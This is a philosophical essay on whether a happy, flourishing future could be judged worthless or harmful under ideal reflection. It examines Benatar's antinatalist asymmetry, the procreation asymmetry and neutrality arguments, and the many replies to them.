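# Whether ideal reflection could judge a good future not worth having

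## What it means to ask whether a good future is worth having

Most people would picture a good future as one where people are free, prosperous and mostly happy. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe such a future, which they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere if they prefer, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose from many cultures and groups. Science keeps advancing without putting the world at risk. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

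Several arguments in moral philosophy lead to the conclusion that a future like this would be no better than its absence, or would be worse. This isn't a contradiction, because "good" has two senses here. A future is good by ordinary standards if it has the things on the list above. It is good in the second sense if someone would still call it good after reasoning about value with full information, unlimited time and no bias. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives a small-scale example of the gap. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. Common-sense utopia is a harder case because the people in it really are happy and no hidden problem would spoil it. If someone reflecting ideally would reject it, the reason would have to lie in what happiness, suffering and existence are worth.

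The arguments are worth considering because some start from premises that many people accept. One such premise is that a couple does not make the world worse by deciding not to have a child, even if the child would have been happy.

### Worthless, harmful, or only far from the best

A future is worthless if it is no better than if it never came about, and harmful if it is worse than that. People who criticise a happy but imperfect future often make a much weaker claim, that it falls far short of what humanity could have achieved. It is easy to slide from this claim into one of the other two.

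Moorhouse and MacAskill make the weaker complaint, and their way of measuring value shows how weak it is. On their definition, future A is more than twice as good as future B if a 50% chance of A, with near-term extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of B. If extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1, then a future with a value of 0.3 is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. A worthless future has a value of 0, so any chance of the best future would be better. A harmful future has a value below 0, so even certain extinction would be better.

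Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that common-sense utopia might fall below 0.5, because a single flaw that its inhabitants never notice could lose most of the possible value. The inhabitants might, for example, own digital minds as property, or build their society around a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept the odd consequence that one should then prefer a gamble with a 40% risk of extinction to a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. Yet they also hold that those futures would be wonderful in absolute terms. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* cautions against reading "a tiny fraction of the best" as "barren, hollow, 'neutral'".

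Some theories don't fit on this line because they don't rank the future against its absence. They also imply that the future is "no better" than its absence, so they count as versions of the worthless verdict, though weaker ones than placing the future at zero.

"There being no such future" also needs defining. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares possible worlds that share the actual past and differ in whether humanity dies out by some date. This comparison leaves aside whether history so far has been worth it, as well as Schopenhauer's opinion that it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. A world without humans still has other animals in it, so an argument based on the total amount of suffering has to include theirs.

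Much of the existing doubt about the future concerns how it will turn out. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good, which, as Mogensen remarks, falls well short of "will". A pessimist can agree that humanity has the potential but predict that it will be wasted. Stipulating common-sense utopia sets this disagreement aside by assuming that the future goes as well as anyone could reasonably ask. Any remaining disagreement is about the value of that future.

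### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers have three main accounts of what it consists in: good and bad experiences, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship that benefit people whether or not they enjoy them. At present, people would mostly make the same choices whichever account they followed, since health and money improve welfare on all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect those choices to differ in a technologically advanced society. A future full of "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss who never grow or choose anything, would be extremely good on the first account and nearly worthless on the third.

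Most theories of population need a zero level of welfare, whatever welfare is. Mogensen describes it as a privileged point on the scale of lifetime welfare, above which a life is worth living and below which it is not. But "worth living" can mean worth starting, which is a judgement about the whole life made from outside, or worth continuing, which depends on what is still to come. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, works out whether a life is worth continuing by counting death as zero and adding up the good and bad that the person can expect from now on. If the sum is +100, the life is worth continuing. If the same person had a dreadful childhood worth −150, the whole life comes to −50, which is below the zero level, even though the years ahead are still well worth having.

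Philosophers disagree about whether the bar is the same for starting a life as for continuing one. Bayne (2010), in *In Defence of Genethical Parity*, argues that it is, and that the test in both cases is roughly whether the good things in the life can be expected to outweigh the bad. David Benatar, the best-known defender of antinatalism (the view that it is wrong, or always a harm, to bring new people into existence), sets a higher bar for starting a life. For example, most people think life without a limb is worth continuing, but most of them, he says, also think it better not to create someone who will lack one.

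Bayne thinks this intuition is less secure than it seems. He asks whether it would be wrong to create a person without the limb in a world where everyone lacked it. People may also be confusing "this life is not worth starting" with "the parents should have had a different child, who would have been better off". Another problem is where to set a higher bar. If clearing it requires a life free of disease and injury, hardly anyone does, and where Benatar sets it, any life with pain in it fails. David Heyd denies that there is a bar, because he thinks existence cannot be better or worse for someone who would otherwise not have existed. Bayne replies with the case of parents who create a child knowing that its life will be short and full of unremitting pain. Surely, he argues, they have done something wrong, and the reason has to do with the child.

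Nearly all the lives in a good future have not started yet, so a verdict against that future is a verdict on starting lives. It does not imply that anyone now alive has a life not worth continuing. Antinatalists can insist on this too. Lougheed (2026), in *Should anti-natalists strive to improve the world?*, argues that even if no lives are worth starting, many are worth continuing, so much so that an antinatalist can reasonably hope for a greatly extended life.

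Leak disputes whether Benatar in particular can keep the two judgements separate. Benatar also believes that even the best human lives go badly, and if the years ahead are bad on balance, he has trouble explaining why death is bad for the person who dies. This argument depends on his bleak estimate of human lives, which is false in common-sense utopia. Leak only assumes the estimate for the sake of argument and doesn't recommend any action based on it.

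### Three positions on extinction

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts opinions about the end of humanity by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or early death, but people disagree about the state.

On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only if the process of going extinct is bad, so if everyone freely chose to have no children and humanity died out painlessly, nothing bad would have happened. *Further-loss views* also count the loss of everything that will now never exist, such as happy lives, finished science, art, or moral agents. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On *pro-extinctionist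 views*, Being Extinct is better than carrying on. Torres, who leans towards equivalence, illustrates the difference with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week and gets worse with each death. When the last person dies, the badness stops growing on the equivalence view and jumps on the further-loss view, enormously if the lost future was vast, while on the pro-extinctionist view things start to improve.

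The worthless verdict is closest to equivalence, and the harmful verdict to pro-extinctionism. The match is loose, because an equivalence theorist can care a great deal that any future people are happy without minding whether there are any, and because a person's position can change with the future in question. Torres reports three grounds for pro-extinctionism. Two of them, the amount of present misery and the destruction of the natural world, do not apply to common-sense utopia, which has ended both. The third is Schopenhauer's philosophical pessimism, which holds that life is an endless alternation of need and boredom with no positive value. Any argument against a *good* future must likewise find fault with existence however well it goes.

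Ranking an outcome as better does not mean that anyone may bring it about. Mogensen treats the ranking of outcomes (an axiology) as one input to the question of what people ought to do, and allows for others, such as rights. Pro-extinctionists mostly agree. Benatar accepts "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but not "killing-extinction". Torres finds that almost no one outside fringe groups such as the Gaia Liberation Front advocates killing everyone. A better outcome also need not be good. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who denies that anything has positive value, considers an empty world the best possible one but would not call it good.

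### What idealising is supposed to do

The best-known version of idealised reasoning is what Sobel calls the full information account. On this account, what is good for a person is determined by what she would prefer if she had full information about how the world is and what each option would be like to live through. In other versions, she also has more time to think, is more consistent or is free from bias. An ideal adviser is this improved self when asked what she wants for her actual self. The extrapolated volition of a person or group is what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

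Improved reasoning could matter for different reasons under realism and subjectivism. Realists hold that facts about value don't depend on what anyone thinks, and that idealising makes people better at tracking them. Subjectivists hold that the right sort of desire makes things valuable. David Enoch asks why subjectivists should then idealise at all. People replace a watch's dying battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to replace the battery. Sobel replies that a careful ice cream taster cleanses the palate between flavours to find out what each one is really like, and that this makes sense even if no flavour is the correct favourite.

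The reply seems right about ice cream, but it is less clear how it helps here. One of the two options is an empty world, and there is nothing it would be like to live in one, so the idealised judge can know all the facts about it but cannot experience it. Sobel's account also concerns what is good for one person, and getting from that to the value of a whole future takes a further step.

A negative verdict would mean different things on the two views. For a realist, an ideal reasoner's rejection of the good future would be strong evidence that it is not worth having, but the reasoner could conceivably be wrong. For a subjectivist, the rejection could not be wrong about what the person being idealised has reason to value, but it might have no authority over anyone else. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* raises a further difficulty for the subjectivist, which it calls indeterminacy.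 The same person can be idealised in many ways, the resulting versions may disagree, and it is not obvious what would make one of them the real one.

### Reflective equilibrium, and two meanings of "could"

Because philosophers rarely have an ideal reasoner to consult, they use reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. John Rawls gave it its standard form. You begin with considered judgements, the ones you make when you are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. That last condition is hard to meet when the topic is whether people should exist. You then look for principles that explain these judgements, and where a principle and a judgement clash, you revise one or the other until they agree.

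"A world of happy people is better than an empty one" is about as firm a starting judgement as anyone has. It would almost certainly survive in a narrow reflective equilibrium, which permits only light tidying of initial judgements. It could be given up in a wide equilibrium, which takes in every plausible principle and the arguments for and against each, and where Rawls treats even convictions as "provisional fixed points". An elegant theory that contradicts the judgement would overturn it only if the theory persuaded the person reflecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the full version of the method "impossibly demanding", so nobody can complete it to find out whether the judgement survives.

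The claim that ideal reflection *could* reject a good future is ambiguous. It may mean that a sound argument leads to that conclusion, or that some actual process of reflection would end there. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives a reason to distinguish the two. It compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start from the same spot will be close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. People who reflect without making factual or logical mistakes may still diverge, because they began with different values or trusted different methods. The essay suggests that with advanced AI, each person might run billions of such reflections.

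If billions of people reflected on the good future, it would hardly be surprising if one of them ended up rejecting it. For a realist, that rejection would prove very little without an argument that others could check. A subjectivist has to take it more seriously, because if the reflection properly idealised the person who began it, its conclusion is what that person has reason to value. The dispute is then about whether the reflection did idealise the person or just led them astray.

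## Benatar's argument that even a happy life harms the one who lives it

Benatar argues that coming into existence harms everyone, however happy their lives are. His argument has few steps, and other philosophers have disputed them since he published *Better Never to Have Been* in 2006. The book's second argument, that human lives go much worse than people think, does not apply to common-sense utopia, so his case against such a future has to rest on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain.

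### The asymmetry

Benatar compares a world in which some person, X, exists with one in which X never does. Pleasure and pain stand in for benefits and harms of every kind, so the argument doesn't assume that only feelings matter. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a reply to a group of critics, restates the comparison, which has four parts:

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present: bad | Absent: good, even if nobody enjoys the absence |
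| **Pleasure** | Present: good | Absent: not bad, unless the absence deprives someone |

The verdicts in the right-hand column are comparative. An absent pain has no value in itself, since nobody is there to feel relieved. Benatar calls it good because it is better than the pain X would otherwise have felt. He calls an absent pleasure "not bad" because nobody is there to go without it, so it is no worse than the pleasure X would have had. X's pain therefore counts against existing, while X's pleasure, though good for X, gives existing no advantage. Never existing is better in one respect and worse in none, so Benatar concludes that it is better for X.

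Thaddeus Metz objected that we can't tell whether existing is worse than never existing without knowing how good the pleasure in a life is and how bad the pain is. Benatar answered that existing is worse whatever the amounts. As Brill observes, this seems to make existence a net harm even if the only bad thing in it were a single pinprick. Without the pinprick, Benatar says, the life would be neither a harm nor a benefit, and we should be indifferent between it and no life at all.

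He illustrates the idea with two people: Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who never falls ill and has no capacity for quick recovery. That capacity is good for Sick, yet Healthy is no worse off without it. Brill objects that quick recovery is only useful as a means, whereas pleasure is good in itself, so the lack of pleasure may be a loss even where nobody needs it. Benatar replies that "pleasure is good in itself" can mean either that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. He accepts only the first. He argues against the second by inventing "shmersons", possible creatures who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears, and he thinks it bizarre to call the world worse for lacking them. The example may be persuasive partly because the pleasure is silly, since it seems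 less bizarre to regret that a dead planet has no music or friendship.

### A hundred billion small harms

Suppose everyone in common-sense utopia has a wonderful life that includes one stubbed toe. On Benatar's argument, coming into existence harmed every one of them, and each new generation adds another hundred billion harms. He concludes that it would be better, all things considered, "if there were no more people", or any more conscious life. On this view the future is harmful, though the asymmetry alone doesn't settle how great the harm is. If no one suffered even a stubbed toe, the future would be worthless rather than good.

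In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper (2023) points out that Benatar's asymmetry concerns only what is better or worse for the individual person. It leaves open whether that person's happy life makes the world better in some other way, for example by bringing it closer to perfection. To conclude that a hundred billion small harms make the world worse, Benatar needs the further premise that no such impersonal value outweighs them.

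Draper also notes that the argument leads to some odd rankings of worlds. Derek Parfit imagined a world containing only Adam and Eve, both blissful, and thought it absurd to say that adding billions of slightly less blissful people would make it worse. Benatar does say this, and Draper points out that Benatar would have to say it even if the added people were *more* blissful than Adam and Eve.

Benatar's argument also commits him to preferring a vast population whose members have very little pleasure and no pain to a smaller one whose members have huge amounts of pleasure and some pain. He concedes this but doubts that such dull, painless lives are possible, because long ones would contain tedium and short ones would contain the evil of ending early. Draper finds this reply unconvincing because hypothetical beings could spend much of their time feeling neither pleasure nor pain, and a short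 life may lack some goods without containing an extra evil.

### Four everyday judgements, and who can explain them

Benatar suspects that most people accept the asymmetry until they see where it leads. He doesn't rely on that, though. He argues that the asymmetry is the best explanation of four judgements that people make anyway:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
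- It is strange to have a child because the child will benefit, but not strange to refrain because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they created the child. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child who never existed, that they didn't.
- We are rightly sad about people suffering far away, but need not mourn the happy people missing from uninhabited islands and planets.

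Harman (2009), in *Critical Study*, thinks ordinary differences in the strength of our reasons can explain why the asymmetry is appealing. We have strong reasons not to cause suffering and much weaker ones to cause good experiences. We act rightly when we decline to create someone who would have suffered horribly, and we may mistake the rightness of that choice for something good about the resulting situation. Draper finds this explanation incomplete, because we have a much stronger reason to give decades of happiness to someone who already exists than to create a new person who will enjoy them, though both acts cause good experiences. Benatar can explain the difference, since only the existing person would otherwise be deprived.

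David DeGrazia suggests that strong duties not to harm, together with the value of reproductive freedom, may explain the judgement about duties. He explains sadness and regret more simply, by the fact that the suffering person exists and the absent happy one doesn't. He rejects the claim that having a child for the child's sake is strange, because once the child exists, someone has benefited.

Benatar's best answer to explanations of this kind comes in his reply to Rivka Weinberg, who holds that interests depend on existence. Wrongly creating a miserable person results in a victim, while failing to create a happy person does not. But creating a happy person results in a beneficiary, while refraining from creating a miserable one does not, so Weinberg needs a reason to count only victims. David Boonin's principle that it is wrong, other things being equal, to make things worse for someone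 who will actually exist has the same problem. One could equally say that it is wrong to pass up making things better for someone who would then actually exist, which would give us a duty to create happy people.

Perhaps victims count for more because avoiding harm has priority over conferring benefits, at least when we decide whether to create someone. Benatar welcomes this suggestion because he thinks human lives contain so much harm that the priority would also lead to antinatalism. But lives in a good future could contain much less harm, and the priority condemns a blissful life with a pinprick in it only if it is absolute. If harms merely weigh more than benefits, say ten times more, the pleasure in such a life still far outweighs the pain, as it does for the child in Boonin's example, who will have a million units of pleasure and a hundred of pain.

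In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) defends a moderate priority of this sort against the antinatalist Christopher Belshaw, who thinks there is always a reason to prevent suffering but no reason to produce pleasure unless someone desires it. McMahan accepts that there is a reason to create well-off people, though a weaker one than the reason not to create people who would be equally badly off. He describes a woman who can take medicine for six weeks before conceiving. If she conceives now, her child will have almost no sense of smell and will enjoy food less. If she takes the medicine first, she will have a different child, whose life will contain more good. Most people think she ought to wait, and the only ground for thinking so is the extra good in a life that hasn't started. McMahan also asks why goods should count for nothing when we consider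 starting a life, given that people reasonably accept a debilitating operation for the sake of good years afterwards.

His view gives up the judgement that there is no reason at all to create happy people. Benatar counts that as an objection and says critics must explain all four judgements, preferably with one principle. But Benatar's own explanation may not fit them either. Yoshizawa (2021), in *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, notes that the judgements concern life as a whole, while Benatar applies the asymmetry to the pains and pleasures within a life. The pinprick case depends on applying it this way. Someone can believe that a miserable life should not be started, and that a happy one does not have to be, without believing that each pain in a happy life counts against starting it while the pleasures count for nothing.

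### Whether the asymmetry makes sense

Harman suspects that Benatar switches between two meanings of "good". The absence of X's pain is plausibly good impersonally, meaning that the world is better without the pain. But to show that creating X harms X, Benatar needs the absence to be better *for X*, who in that case doesn't exist. He answers that he is judging by the interests X would have if X existed. Judged by those interests, though, the absence of X's pleasure would seem to be bad. Harman argues that, on either meaning, if absent pain is good because the pain would have been bad, then absent pleasure ought to be bad because the pleasure would have been good.

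In *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, Bradley (2010) makes the more radical charge that the asymmetry is incoherent. Logicians have defined "good" in two main ways. On the first, a thing is good if it is better than its absence, so if pleasure is good, Benatar cannot deny that it is an advantage. On the second, a thing is good if it is better than something indifferent. An absent pleasure is neither good nor bad, which seems to make it indifferent, so pleasure is again better than its absence.

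Benatar can respond to both, but his options are limited. He can say that pleasure is better than its absence only when somebody exists to go without it. He can also say that X's absent pleasure doesn't have even neutral value, because it isn't a state of any person. Bradley replies that X's absent pain isn't a state of any person either. If the absent pleasure has no value for that reason, neither does the absent pain, and never existing loses its only advantage.

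One possible reply is that pleasure and its absence are incomparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equal. Bradley sees no reason to say this about pleasure but not about pain, except that it rescues the argument. He adds that if absent pleasures can be compared with absent pains, and pleasures with pains, then a chain of comparisons will connect pleasure to its absence.

### From "worse in one respect" to "worse"

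Even if the four verdicts in the table are right, Benatar still has to show that "worse in one respect and better in none" implies "worse overall". He assumes that a bad change plus a neutral change is bad overall, an assumption the philosopher Johann Frick named the decomposition principle. Mogensen argues that Benatar's own opinions give him a strong reason to reject this principle, even though it sounds like simple arithmetic.

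Take three possibilities for one person, with numbers for welfare in two periods of life:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| **Never exists** | none | none |
| **Mild life** | 1 | 1 |
| **Mixed life** | 5 | −1 |

The mild life has no suffering, only faint pleasure throughout. The mixed life has a period of pure bliss and then mild suffering. Benatar is indifferent between the mild life and never existing. The mixed life seems better than the mild one, since the person gains four units in the first period and gives up two in the second.

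Benatar believes that the mixed life is worse than never existing. But the mixed life is better than the mild life, so if he were right, never existing would also be better than the mild life, which he denies. The mixed life is therefore not worse than never existing, despite the suffering in it. The same reasoning shows that the blissful life with a pinprick is not worse than never existing, because it is surely better than eighty years of faint contentment.

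To avoid the result, Benatar could deny that the mixed life is better than the mild one. Mogensen thinks he would then have to deny that anyone could be better off for undergoing pain at one time for greater happiness at another. That is hard to accept, and Benatar allows in his reply to Weinberg that balancing harms against benefits may be reasonable within a life. He might say that the balance changes when the choice is whether to start the life. But then it would be better to start the mild life even though the mixed life is better for the person living it.

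Brown's *Reply to Benatar* (2013) raises a related problem using two painless lives, one with more pleasure than the other. Benatar is indifferent between each of these lives and never existing. If this means that each is exactly as good as never existing, then the two lives are equally good, yet the one with more pleasure is better.

The natural repair is to read Benatar's indifference as incomparability, but then the decomposition principle fails. Suppose that a career in music and a career in law are incomparable for someone. Cutting the musician's pay by a pound a year makes the music career slightly worse than it was, but not necessarily worse than the law career. Similarly, adding a small harm to a life that is incomparable with never existing need not make that life worse than never existing. Any harm would make it worse if the two were exactly equal. Benatar's last step requires exact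 equality, which Brown's example rules out.

Draper accepts all four verdicts in Benatar's table but holds that pain is bad unconditionally, while pleasure is valuable only if the person who has it exists at some time. The standards for judging a life therefore depend on whether the person exists. If Jane exists and has an exceptionally good life, her pleasure counts, and existing is better. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value and only the pain she would have had counts, so never existing is better. Draper thinks neither set of standards deserves priority, and that existing and never existing are incomparable when the two sets conflict. If Jane's life would be miserable, never existing is better by both sets. This view gives the same results as Benatar's on the four everyday judgements without implying that a happy life is worse than never existing.

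Benatar could reply that only the standards common to both outcomes should count, which would leave just the badness of pain. Draper rejects this because it contradicts the common-sense view that it would not be better for someone with a very good life never to have existed. This is a rather weak argument against Benatar, because it relies on the judgement he asks people to give up. It is more persuasive alongside Mogensen's case, where the problem comes from a ranking that Benatar himself accepts.

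On Draper's view, common-sense utopia is not harmful, but it is still worthless in a weak sense. For the inhabitants' own good, their future is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to its absence. Draper believes there are also impersonal reasons to prefer the happy life, and these could make the future better overall than its absence.

Philosophers disagree about how much Benatar's antinatalism depends on the asymmetry. Hallich (2022), in *David Benatar's Argument from Asymmetry*, defends the asymmetry argument with qualifications and considers it central to the position. Magnusson (2019) rejects each of its premises and thinks that Benatar's case depends on his argument about the quality of life. If Magnusson is right, Benatar has no remaining argument against a future in which the quality of life is superb.

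### Can never existing be better or worse for anyone?

All of this assumes that a person's existence can be compared, for that person, with never existing. John Broome argues for Heyd's view that it can't. If living were better for a woman than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for. So living cannot be better for her than never having lived, and by the same reasoning it cannot be worse. Krister Bykvist adds that nothing has even neutral value for people in a world where they don't exist, so they have no level of welfare there to compare with their actual level.

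If Broome and Bykvist are right, Benatar's conclusion is false, because never existing is not better for anyone. But on their view, the inhabitants of common-sense utopia are not better off for existing either. People who think this future is better than none would have to say that it makes the world better without making anyone better off than if they had never lived. Bayne's case of the child created for a short life of unremitting pain is also a problem for Broome and Bykvist's view.

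Nils Holtug defends comparing a life with never existing. He reasons that a life with more good than bad has a surplus of value for the person who lives it, that never existing has none, and that a surplus is preferable to nothing. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz avoid assigning any level of welfare to people who don't exist. They imagine a guardian angel who cares only about one person and ask what the angel should prefer for that person's sake. The angel should presumably prefer a happy life to no life, and no life to a life of torment.

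Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also reject a step in Broome's argument. They argue that "better for her" is a relation between a woman and two outcomes, so it can hold only if she exists. Since she does exist, living can be better for her. If she had never existed, nothing would have been better or worse for her, but the comparison still holds in the actual world. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, likewise argues that bringing people into existence can benefit or harm them.

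On these views, common-sense utopia is better for each of its inhabitants than never existing, which is the opposite of what Benatar claims. But if that future never came about, nobody would be worse off. Someone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody who exists in it could therefore still be indifferent to losing that future.

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit took a middle position. He suggested that causing someone to exist can be good for that person even if it isn't better for them than never existing. McMahan applies the same idea to creating someone who will spend decades in agony, with no possibility of suicide or euthanasia. He thinks the best explanation of why this is wrong is that it would be bad for that person, though not worse for them than never existing.

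The middle position avoids Broome's argument because it makes no comparison with a world in which the person is missing. For the same reason, it doesn't help Benatar, whose asymmetry depends on absent pains and pleasures. On the middle position, X's pain is bad for X and X's pleasure is good for X. A life that is mostly bliss is then good for the person who lives it, so common-sense utopia is good for everyone in it. This doesn't settle whether such a future is better than no future, but McMahan's view implies that it gives us some reason to bring that future about.

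### Approval after the fact

Pallies argues in *Pessimism and Procreation* that even if Benatar is right that coming into existence makes people worse off, creating them could often be permissible because they will approve of it. In his example, you are watching a meteor shower and considering whether to wake your father, who is ill and needs his sleep. Waking him will make his nausea and headaches worse, and he will sleep through a sunrise that you would otherwise have watched together and that he would have treasured just as much. He will be worse off overall, but you know him well enough to be confident that he will be glad you woke him, perhaps because he cares about you or because he treasures the memory for its own sake.

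Pallies thinks it could be permissible to wake him. The harm is a reason not to, but his expected approval weakens that reason, and your wish for company may then be enough to justify waking him. Insisting that only his welfare counts would be paternalistic. Pallies reasons the same way about parents, who often have good reason to expect that a child will be glad to exist. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia would presumably be gladder to exist than anyone now alive.

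The father's approval comes from a character he already has, whereas children get much of their character from the people who create and raise them. *Imposing a Lifestyle* (Häyry and Sukenick 2023) raises a similar worry while looking for a better argument for antinatalism. Defenders of having children expect that careful genetic selection, parental love and moral education will lead the children to consent in retrospect. Häyry and Sukenick reply that it may be wrong to impose a belief in life's meaning on young people who can't yet assess it. A civilisation able to design its descendants could make them grateful for almost any life. Common-sense utopia is less open to this suspicion than most futures because its people can choose among many cultures, but someone will still have shaped their minds.

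Seana Shiffrin doubts that gratitude settles the matter, even when nobody has manufactured it. In her best-known example, a rich man who can't reach the people of a nearby island drops cubes of gold on them from a plane, and one cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be glad, on the whole, to have the gold, but the rich man still seems to owe him an apology for putting him at risk without his consent. Nobody can ask future people for consent either, and unlike the islanders, they would lose nothing if nobody created them.

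Pallies's argument also concerns what people may do, not how outcomes rank. The father approves and is still worse off, so everyone in the good future could approve of having been created and Benatar's verdict that it harmed them would still stand. Even on the question of what people may do, approval only weakens the reason against creating people. A reason to create them has to come from somewhere else, such as the wishes of those already alive.

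It also matters whether people's actual approval counts or the approval they would give after ideal reflection. Actual approval is unlikely to be unanimous among a hundred billion people, and nobody can appeal to approval after ideal reflection without first knowing whether people would then approve of their existence.

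## The last generation that may choose to have no children

A more widely accepted asymmetry than Benatar's concerns whole lives rather than the pains and pleasures within a single life. Nils Holtug described a case in 2004 where it seems to favour the end of humanity. The last few people on Earth can carry on the human race or have no children. If they carry on, billions of people will follow, and nearly all will be happy, but among so many a few are sure to be miserable. Under this asymmetry, their misery counts against creating them, while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing" (Holtug, quoted by Mogensen). It therefore seems best for the last people to have no children.

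### The procreation asymmetry

Jan Narveson first discussed this asymmetry in 1967, and Jeff McMahan later named it. Frick's *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014) distinguishes two versions. On the normative version, there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. On the evaluative version, adding a life not worth living makes the world worse, but adding a life worth living does not make it better.

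Holtug's case relies on the evaluative version of the asymmetry. Everyone in common-sense utopia is happy, so this version seems to make that future no better than its absence. A single miserable life would then appear to make it harmful.

People rely on something like the asymmetry without noticing. John Broome points out that when we judge the value of safer roads, we count the welfare of the people we save but ignore that of their descendants, although the descendants' total welfare is usually far greater. Broome argued against the asymmetry for almost fifteen years and, as Frick notes, still admitted that he found it appealing.

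### What "neutral" can mean

Broome showed that the neutrality of adding a happy life can't mean that the world with the extra life is exactly as good as the world without it. Suppose it did, and that Afryea has a life at welfare level 5. Adding Beom-seok at either level 5 or level 6 would leave the world exactly as good as before. The two larger worlds would then be exactly as good as each other, although they contain the same people and Beom-seok is better off in the second.

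Defenders of neutrality can say instead that the larger world is neither better than the smaller one, nor worse, nor exactly as good. The two worlds are incomparable, like the careers in music and law. This avoids the contradiction but has a surprising consequence, which Mogensen sets out with three possible worlds:

| | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| **Afryea alone** | 5 | does not exist |
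| **Unequal pair** | 5 | 1 |
| **Equal pair** | 4 | 4 |

The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, since the same people exist, their total welfare is higher and neither is worse off than the other. Neutrality implies that the unequal pair is not worse than Afryea alone. The equal pair is therefore not worse than Afryea alone, because if it were, the unequal pair, being worse than the equal pair, would be too.

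Yet going from Afryea alone to the equal pair makes Afryea worse off, which is bad, and adds a happy life, which is supposed to be neutral. The result is not worse overall. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things.

Holtug's argument needs the decomposition principle, as Benatar's did, with the miserable lives as the bad change and the happy lives as the neutral one. But anyone who accepts neutrality, and agrees that the equal pair is better than the unequal one, has to reject that principle. Mogensen also gives a more direct version, following an argument by Tomi Francis, in which one of the added lives is miserable:

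| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Afryea alone** | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| **Two modest lives added** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **One miserable, one happy life added** | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The third world seems better than the second, because Csaba gains four units and Beom-seok loses only two. Neutrality implies that the second is not worse than a world with only Afryea. So the third is not worse either, even though it contains a miserable life.

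The last generation can reason in the same way. They can compare a future in which everybody's life is barely worth living with one in which billions flourish and a few are miserable. Anyone who prefers the second must conclude that it is not worse than having no future. Someone could refuse to prefer it because they think no gain to the many could make up for what the few go through. But that claim about how bad suffering can be is separate from the procreation asymmetry.

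Frick has since tried to avoid the result that the equal pair is not worse than Afryea alone. He now argues that whether one outcome is better than another can depend on which other outcomes are available. On this view, if the only options are Afryea alone and the equal pair, Afryea alone is better, because everyone in the equal pair has less welfare than Afryea has alone. Mogensen replies that these outcomes might come about without anyone choosing between them, in which case there are no options for the ranking to depend on.

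### How neutrality cancels good things too

It would be convenient for the last generation if happy lives cancelled only what is bad about the future. They could then go on to have children for other reasons, perhaps because they value science or art. Another of Mogensen's examples shows why this may not work:

| | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| **Afryea alone** | 5 | does not exist |
| **Afryea better off, unequal pair** | 6 | 1 |
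| **Equal pair** | 5 | 5 |

Neutrality implies that the equal pair is not better than Afryea alone. But the equal pair is better than the unequal pair, so the unequal pair can't be better than Afryea alone either. Afryea has one more unit of welfare in the unequal pair than alone, so adding a person with a life worth living has cancelled that gain.

If this can happen to Afryea's gain, it can happen to the value of anything else that depends on people existing. A future full of happy, creative people might then be judged worthless in the weaker sense, neither better nor worse than no future, however much good it contained besides their happiness.

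Broome thinks this greed removes neutrality's appeal. The intuition was supposed to let us ignore changes in the number of people, as we do with road safety. But if added lives can cancel other goods and bads, we can't ignore them, and a person's descendants might cancel the value of saving that person's life. He therefore keeps the decomposition principle and gives up neutrality. Many of the philosophers who responded to him did the opposite.

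### Reasons that depend on someone's existence

Tables like these show what follows from the asymmetry, but not why misery should count and happiness should not. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, offers the explanation that our reasons to give people welfare are conditional on those people existing. He thinks philosophers have gone wrong by treating welfare as something to promote, so that more of it is always better.

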